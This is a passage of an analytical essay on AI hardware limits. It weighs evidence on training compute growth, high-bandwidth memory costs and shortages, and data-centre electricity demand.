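Training has also used more and more computation. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI, in *AI and Compute* (2018), found that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is more than elevenfold a year. That pace did not last. If it had, the largest run of mid-2025 would have taken more than 10^31 operations, up from about 1.6 × 10^23 in 2017 for AlphaGo Zero, the largest run in their data.

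The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4 (released in July 2025), used about 5 × 10^26 operations, 80 times as many as Llama 3 70B. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four to six. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that final training runs account for a minority of what AI companies spend on computation for research and development. The rest goes to experiments and other work, so the size of the final run is an incomplete measure of what a model took to develop.

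The performance of leading AI supercomputers has grown more slowly than the computing power used in training runs. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues collected data on 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025 for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), and found that the performance of the leading ones grew 2.5-fold a year. According to Heffernan's account of the study, the number of chips and the performance per chip each grew about 1.6-fold a year. The computing power used in training grew faster partly because the runs became longer.

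More recent figures for whole data centres show faster growth. Epoch AI reports that the largest computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, rising from the equivalent of 80,000 H100s to 300,000 by June 2025.

The processing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (Juniewicz and You, 2026, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown but cannot rule out chance, or a lull before the sales figures include Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips.

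### Why these trends cannot identify the limit

Models trained with more computation usually do better, but developers increased parameters, training text and memory at the same time. The same correlation would therefore appear if memory mattered more, although people often take it as proof that computation is what limits AI.

Suppose a model's score rises by *a* points for every tenfold increase in training computation and by another *b* points for every tenfold increase in parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind recommended increasing parameters and training text in equal proportion, so developers who follow them use ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text when they have a hundred times as much computation. The score then rises by 2*a* + *b*. A gain of 20 points could come entirely from computation (*a* = 10, *b* = 0) or entirely from parameters (*a* = 0, *b* = 20).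 More models built to the same recipe would fit both explanations equally well.

Companies have increased computation mostly in ways that also add memory. According to an Epoch AI breakdown that Heffernan reports, the number of chips used to train leading models has grown 1.7-fold a year since 2018, the length of training 1.5-fold and the speed of each chip 1.4-fold. Each additional chip has its own memory, and faster chips usually have more of it. Only longer training adds computation without adding memory, and it usually adds training text too.

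Gholami and colleagues make a similar argument for the other side. They observe that researchers designed larger models each time single-chip memory grew, and conclude that more memory would allow further innovation. But chips with more memory were also faster, so their graph cannot show which improvement researchers were waiting for. It does show that researchers preferred models that fit on one chip, which are simpler to train and test.

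They also found that the number of parameters in leading models grew 410-fold every two years between 2018 and 2022, while the memory of one chip only doubled. At that rate, leading models would have grown from GPT-3's 175 billion parameters in 2020 to 72 trillion in 2022. Kimi K2, one of the largest openly released models of 2025, has about one trillion. A shortage of memory may have stopped the growth, but Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2022 that developers were training their models on too little text for their size, which was a good reason to stop adding parameters even if there was enough memory.

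GPT-5 is evidence that hardware is not the only limit on machine intelligence. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI had probably trained it with less computation than GPT-4.5, a less capable model released less than six months earlier. Epoch's explanation was that further training in reasoning had become a better use of computation than a larger initial run. OpenAI charged a fifteenth as much for GPT-5's output as for GPT-4.5's, which suggests that GPT-5 is also smaller, though OpenAI has not published either model's size. If both inferences are right, better methods let OpenAI build a more capable model with less computation and memory.

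### What a separating test would need

The experiments with mixtures of experts and looped networks varied one resource while holding the other fixed. However, the networks had at most tens of billions of parameters, and the researchers counted parameters without measuring the effect of memory speed or room for the KV cache. A better test would repeat the experiments at the size of today's leading models, using the same training text and methods. It would vary memory capacity and bandwidth separately and test the finished models on both knowledge and long reasoning.

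That would show how much each resource contributes. To find out which one is the limit, the researchers would also have to compare costs. They could give several teams the same budget, have one spend an extra 10% on memory and another an extra 10% on processing power, and see whose system improved more.

Some chips on the market come close to separating the effects of memory and processing power. The H200 differs from the H100 almost only in its memory. The H20, which Nvidia designed for sale in China under American export rules, has more memory than an H100 (96 GB) and reads it faster (4 TB per second), but does only about 15% as much 16-bit arithmetic. An H20 could generate text for a single user about a fifth faster than an H100, but training on it would take nearly seven times as long. The comparison does not settle how much each resource contributes to ability, because Chinese companies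 with H20s differ from American companies with H100s in many other ways.

### The cost of memory in 2026

Without such a test, prices and purchases are the best evidence of which resource is scarce. Epoch AI estimates the cost of the parts in AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon.

| Component | Share of cost, early 2024 | Share of cost, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | 52% | 63% |
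| Processor silicon | 14% | 13% |
| Packaging that joins them | 19% | 15% |
| Other parts | 15% | 10% |

Total spending on these parts rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase. Contract prices are secret, so the shares are uncertain. If all the errors in the estimates pushed memory's share the same way, it could be as low as 54% or as high as 73% in late 2025, but it would still be by far the largest.

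Memory's large share of the cost does not make it the binding constraint, and in one way is evidence against that. At these shares, 10% more memory on every chip would add about 6.3% to the cost of the parts, while 10% more processor silicon would add 1.3%. Memory therefore has to improve performance nearly five times as much to be an equally good purchase. It is clearly the better purchase for a company whose processors sit idle waiting for the KV cache, because more silicon would bring no improvement. For a company that mostly trains models, silicon is probably better. The comparison is rough, because more silicon also needs more packaging and power, and customers pay Nvidia far more than the parts cost.

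Designers have still chosen to spend more on memory. The H200 sold so well that Nvidia had nearly stopped shipping H100s by early 2025. This suggests many customers thought the H200's extra memory was worth paying for.

### Shortages and prices

Epoch AI also estimates that in 2025 the four chip designers used more than 90% of the world's supply of high-bandwidth memory and of advanced packaging, but only about 12% of the most advanced processor silicon. It concludes that memory and packaging were the main bottlenecks. Phones and PCs use most of the remaining silicon, and AI companies can outbid phone and PC makers for it.

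The 90% figure is weaker evidence of a shortage than it seems, because manufacturers make high-bandwidth memory almost entirely for AI chips, which would use nearly all of it even if it were plentiful. Whether this memory is scarce depends on how easily manufacturers can make more. They can convert factories that produce ordinary memory, but Micron, a memory manufacturer, estimates that a gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much silicon as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, so each conversion takes a lot of ordinary memory off the market.

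Prices show that this has happened. *High-Bandwidth Memory* (Grunewald and Akula, 2026) reports that the price of ordinary memory rose an estimated 50% in the last quarter of 2025, largely because manufacturers had moved production to high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI reports that the price of high-bandwidth memory spiked in early 2026. Meanwhile, processing power kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have delivered about 49% more performance per dollar each year since 2023.

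This reversed a long decline in memory prices. A gigabyte of ordinary memory cost very roughly $200 in 2001 and $2 to $3 in 2023. Holding Llama 3 70B in main memory would have cost about $28,000 at the earlier price and less than $500 at the later one. Even after the recent increases, an individual can afford the memory to hold a model that would have been too expensive to hold in 2001. The shortage affects companies that want to serve millions of users, but has little effect on whether a machine can hold a large model.

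Companies kept buying all the memory that manufacturers could produce even after prices rose and each dollar bought less of it, which suggests that they still expected a good return.

Forecasts differ on how long the shortage will last. The International Energy Agency, which Patel and Singh cite, expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory until at least the end of 2027. Reuters reported in August 2026 that SK Hynix, the largest manufacturer, expected it to last through 2030. SK Hynix benefits when customers fear a long shortage and sign long contracts, so its forecast deserves some caution.

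Bottlenecks in this industry can also change quickly. According to Epoch AI, AI chip production was limited by packaging in late 2024 and by memory in 2025. Memory is short partly because of demand for AI in general. Epoch AI finds that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, roughly three times as fast as the capacity to produce them. When demand grows that much faster than supply, every part of a computer can be in short supply at once.

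### Electric power

Some people expect electricity to be a tighter limit than memory. Centrum.cz's *Nvidia Kyber navýší spotřebu racku na 75násobek aktuálního průměru* (2026) reports this argument from Jessie Dong, an AI researcher at Stanford. An average rack in an existing data centre draws about 8 kilowatts. A rack of H100s needs about 40 kilowatts, and a rack of the generation that includes the B200 needs about 120. Nvidia's coming Kyber rack needs 600 kilowatts, and almost no existing building has the wiring and cooling for that.

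The figures per rack exaggerate the problem somewhat, because each new rack also does much more work. In Pilz and colleagues' data, the performance of leading supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year but performance per watt grew only 1.34-fold, so they needed nearly twice as much power every year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that AI computing worldwide consumes tens of gigawatts, comparable to the consumption of New York State.

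The supply of electricity can limit computing power even though electricity is cheap compared with the machines that use it. The data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1.1 gigawatts of power and cost about $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. At $70 per megawatt-hour, running it at full power for a year costs about $675 million, or 2% of the construction cost. If the equipment lasts five years, each month it stands idle waiting for a connection to the grid wastes about $580 million, far more than a month's electricity would cost.

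The largest companies have so far found enough electricity for their data centres. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI tripled its data centres' power capacity in both 2024 and 2025. Smaller operators may be unable to do the same, because they cannot build their own power stations and have to use existing buildings.

Moving data takes much of the energy in an AI processor, so an operator with a fixed supply of electricity can produce more tokens by buying more efficient memory. If companies cannot get electricity for new processors, they will order fewer of them and need less memory, which Centrum.cz suggests could give memory manufacturers time to catch up. But memory prices rose in late 2025 and early 2026, which indicates that limits on electricity had not yet held back demand enough for that to happen.
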